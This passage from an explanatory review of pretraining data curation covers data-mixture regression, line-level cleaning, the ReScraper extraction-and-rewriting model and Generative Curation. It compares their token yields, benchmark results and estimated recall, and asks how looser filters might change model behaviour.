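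The Marin team then trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of the buckets. They fitted a regression to the results to estimate benchmark performance from the 200 sampling weights, and used it to choose the weights for a large run. A linear fit would put all the weight on the single best bucket, so a usable regression has to allow for diminishing returns or limit the range of the weights.

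Held argues that some documents are worth repeating many times, while rougher ones are still useful because a model will be given messy text in use. The second point is a reason to keep poor pages even when good ones are plentiful. However, the regression can favour messy text only if training on it improves benchmark scores. Weights chosen with small models may also favour the top bands too strongly for a large model, if Mizrahi and colleagues' result for filtering applies to weighting.

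Much of Marin's text also comes from a few large collections, including those of NVIDIA and Hugging Face, whose developers had already filtered or processed it, so giving a low band more weight can't restore pages that an earlier filter deleted.

*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) found that repeating a selected part of the data can make training less efficient. The largest model it tested had only 344 million parameters, and repeated text always made up a tenth of the tokens, so it is hard to say how many repeats would harm a large model.

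### Trimming and rewriting pages

Filters and weights apply to whole pages, whereas line-level cleaning can keep the good part of a page. Henriksson and colleagues did this with a trained classifier. The pipeline in *FLUX* uses hand-written rules, and removes lines rather than whole pages wherever it can. After deduplication, it kept 27.2 billion tokens, compared with 23.4 billion for a standard set of whole-page rules. It also raised the average benchmark score of a 530-million-parameter model from 44.2 to 45.5.

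Yu and colleagues trained ReScraper, a language model with only 0.6 billion parameters, both to extract a page's text and to decide what to do with it. ReScraper processes the page as numbered lines, including menus and footers. It first lists the lines that aren't part of the main content, then chooses one of four operations: keep the remaining text, edit it by deleting lines or phrases, delete the page, or rewrite it. Except when rewriting, it outputs only a short list of what to remove, so it takes little compute to run and can't alter the writer's words.

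The training examples came from three larger or more specialised models. One extracted the main text, and a 27-billion-parameter model decided whether to keep, edit or delete it. A third model rewrote pages marked for deletion if the FineWeb-Edu classifier gave them at least 1 out of 5 for educational value.

Advertisements are among the pages most affected by this rewriting. The 27-billion-parameter model was instructed to delete pure advertisements, but a page can score 1 on the FineWeb-Edu scale for basic information surrounded by promotion. A sales page that explains how a heat pump works might therefore be rewritten as a clear explanation, recovering useful text that an ordinary advertisement filter would discard. But the rewriting model had learned to stay faithful to its source, so it could also repeat some of the seller's claims in better prose.

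Yu and colleagues applied ReScraper and several other methods to the same 18 million pages and trained models of three sizes. The scores are averages over 22 tasks, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect:

| Method | Different tokens left (billions) | 400 million parameters | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 17.7 | 13.3 | 22.5 | 28.0 |
| FineWeb rules | 5.2 | 14.7 | 23.0 | 27.9 |
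| RefinedWeb rules | 7.0 | 12.6 | 25.3 | 30.1 |
| UltraX, which edits pages | 10.8 | 13.9 | 26.2 | 30.6 |
| DataOrchestra, which uses several models | 13.6 | 14.6 | 25.6 | 30.7 |
| ReScraper | 7.4 | 15.3 | 27.3 | 31.8 |

Yu and colleagues report relative gains of 3.8–4.7% over the best alternative at each model size, equal to 0.7 points for the smallest models and 1.2 for the other two sizes. None of the alternatives included a quality classifier such as the one from *DataComp-LM*, so it is unclear whether ReScraper would outperform such a classifier or improve results when combined with one.

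ReScraper left much less text than the other two model-based methods in the table, so keeping more text doesn't explain its result. In the largest runs, the model trained on ReScraper's text went through it about 7.5 times, compared with four or five times for the other two methods, and still performed better. At this scale, better text evidently made up for the extra repetition.

Yu and colleagues also disabled one operation at a time in the 1.4-billion-parameter setting. The score fell from 27.3 to 22.8 when menus and other clutter were left in place, to 25.0 without deleting whole pages, to 25.2 without rewriting, and to 26.7 without editing. So discarding whole pages still helped, even when the model could repair them. Rewriting raised the score by 2.1 points while adding only about 0.8 billion tokens.

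ReScraper reportedly kept 95% of the pages that the FineWeb-Edu classifier scored 1 or higher, whereas RefinedWeb's rules kept 70%. This is weaker evidence of good recall than it seems, because the same classifier and threshold were used to choose which pages to rescue in the training examples.

### Generative Curation and the text that earlier filters lost

In *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, Liang (2026) gives a language model a page's raw code and a written specification of useful training text. The model follows the specification to convert the page into text or discard it, without imitating a reference set or predicting a grade. A developer can change what counts as useful by editing the specification instead of collecting new examples.

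From a fixed pool of Common Crawl pages, this method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as *DataComp-LM*'s and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. Models of 157 million to 2.9 billion parameters trained on the result scored up to 12.9% lower in bits per byte, a measure of prediction error, than models trained on data from either alternative. Some of that gain may come from quantity, since keeping more of a fixed pool means repeating less data during training.

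Running a large model on every page of the web would take a lot of compute, so Liang trained a cascade of three small models to imitate it: a fastText classifier, a transformer with 26 million parameters and a BERT model with 68 million. In a cascade, the fastest model usually handles the easy pages, leaving fewer for the slower ones. Liang's cascade agreed with the large model on 94.6% of decisions to keep or discard a page. The significance of that figure depends on how many pages the large model discards, since a classifier that rejects nearly everything can score well, as in the Arabic test.

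The cascade's text nevertheless led to better models than the large model's text did. At the two larger sizes, the best bits per byte was another 5.3–9.1% lower. This may be because the cascade uses so little compute that it can process far more pages. Liang used it to build Atlantic-CC, a corpus of 17.1 trillion tokens, enough for a 15-trillion-token run without repetition.

The factor of 13.5 suggests that earlier pipelines discarded a lot of usable text, but the quality classifier discarded only part of it. The *DataComp-LM* corpus has 3.8 trillion tokens, chosen from 24 trillion that had already passed extraction, rule-based filtering and deduplication. Removing the classifier would therefore multiply the yield by only about 6.3. If the proportions are similar in Liang's pool, the earlier steps must account for at least another factor of 2.1.

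The choice of text extractor alone can greatly change how much text is kept. *FLUX* compared three extractors on the same crawl files. One produced 35.5 billion English tokens and the other two about 54 billion each, but a small model trained on the smallest version scored highest, at 43.3, compared with 41.2 and 40.9 for the others.

The ratio of 13.5 gives a rough estimate of recall. If all the text from Generative Curation is usable and includes everything that *DataComp-LM*'s method kept, that method's recall is 1/13.5, or about 7%. If only half of the text is usable, but that half includes everything *DataComp-LM*'s method kept, recall is about 15%. Both figures cover the whole pipeline and depend on how one language model applied one specification. The low recall was partly deliberate, because *DataComp-LM*'s method was designed to keep only the best tenth of the pages. For Nemotron-CC,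 the first calculation gives 77%, or less if its tokens include machine-written text.

The lower prediction error suggests that much of the recovered text is useful to a model. To check whether it is also well written, people could read a sample of the pages that Generative Curation kept and the older filters discarded.

### What looser filters might do to behaviour

Keeping more of the crawl is likely to bring back promotional text as well as useful pages. A strict fastText filter sharply cut the share of product pages in Wettig and colleagues' sample. A looser filter would presumably leave more of them, so base models might write more sales copy. Rewriting could have a different effect, because it gives part of the corpus the rewriting model's style.

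The published results for these methods provide little evidence about either possibility. Mizrahi and colleagues measured accuracy and prediction on benchmarks, but did not check whether the gains survived post-training. Yu and colleagues also examined the data itself, and found that ReScraper's text had a higher share of distinct word sequences than the other methods' output. This is evidence against crude repetition, but a varied corpus can still have a uniform tone. The results for *FLUX* are benchmark scores, those for Generative Curation are prediction errors, and Marin's regression is fitted to benchmarks.

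*Olmo 3* comes closest to measuring behaviour. Its developers tested candidate mixes for a later stage of pretraining partly by how well the resulting models responded to post-training. They also scored the finished assistants on chat and instruction following. Those scores reflect the whole training process, so they can't show whether sampling better web pages more often changed how the assistants write.
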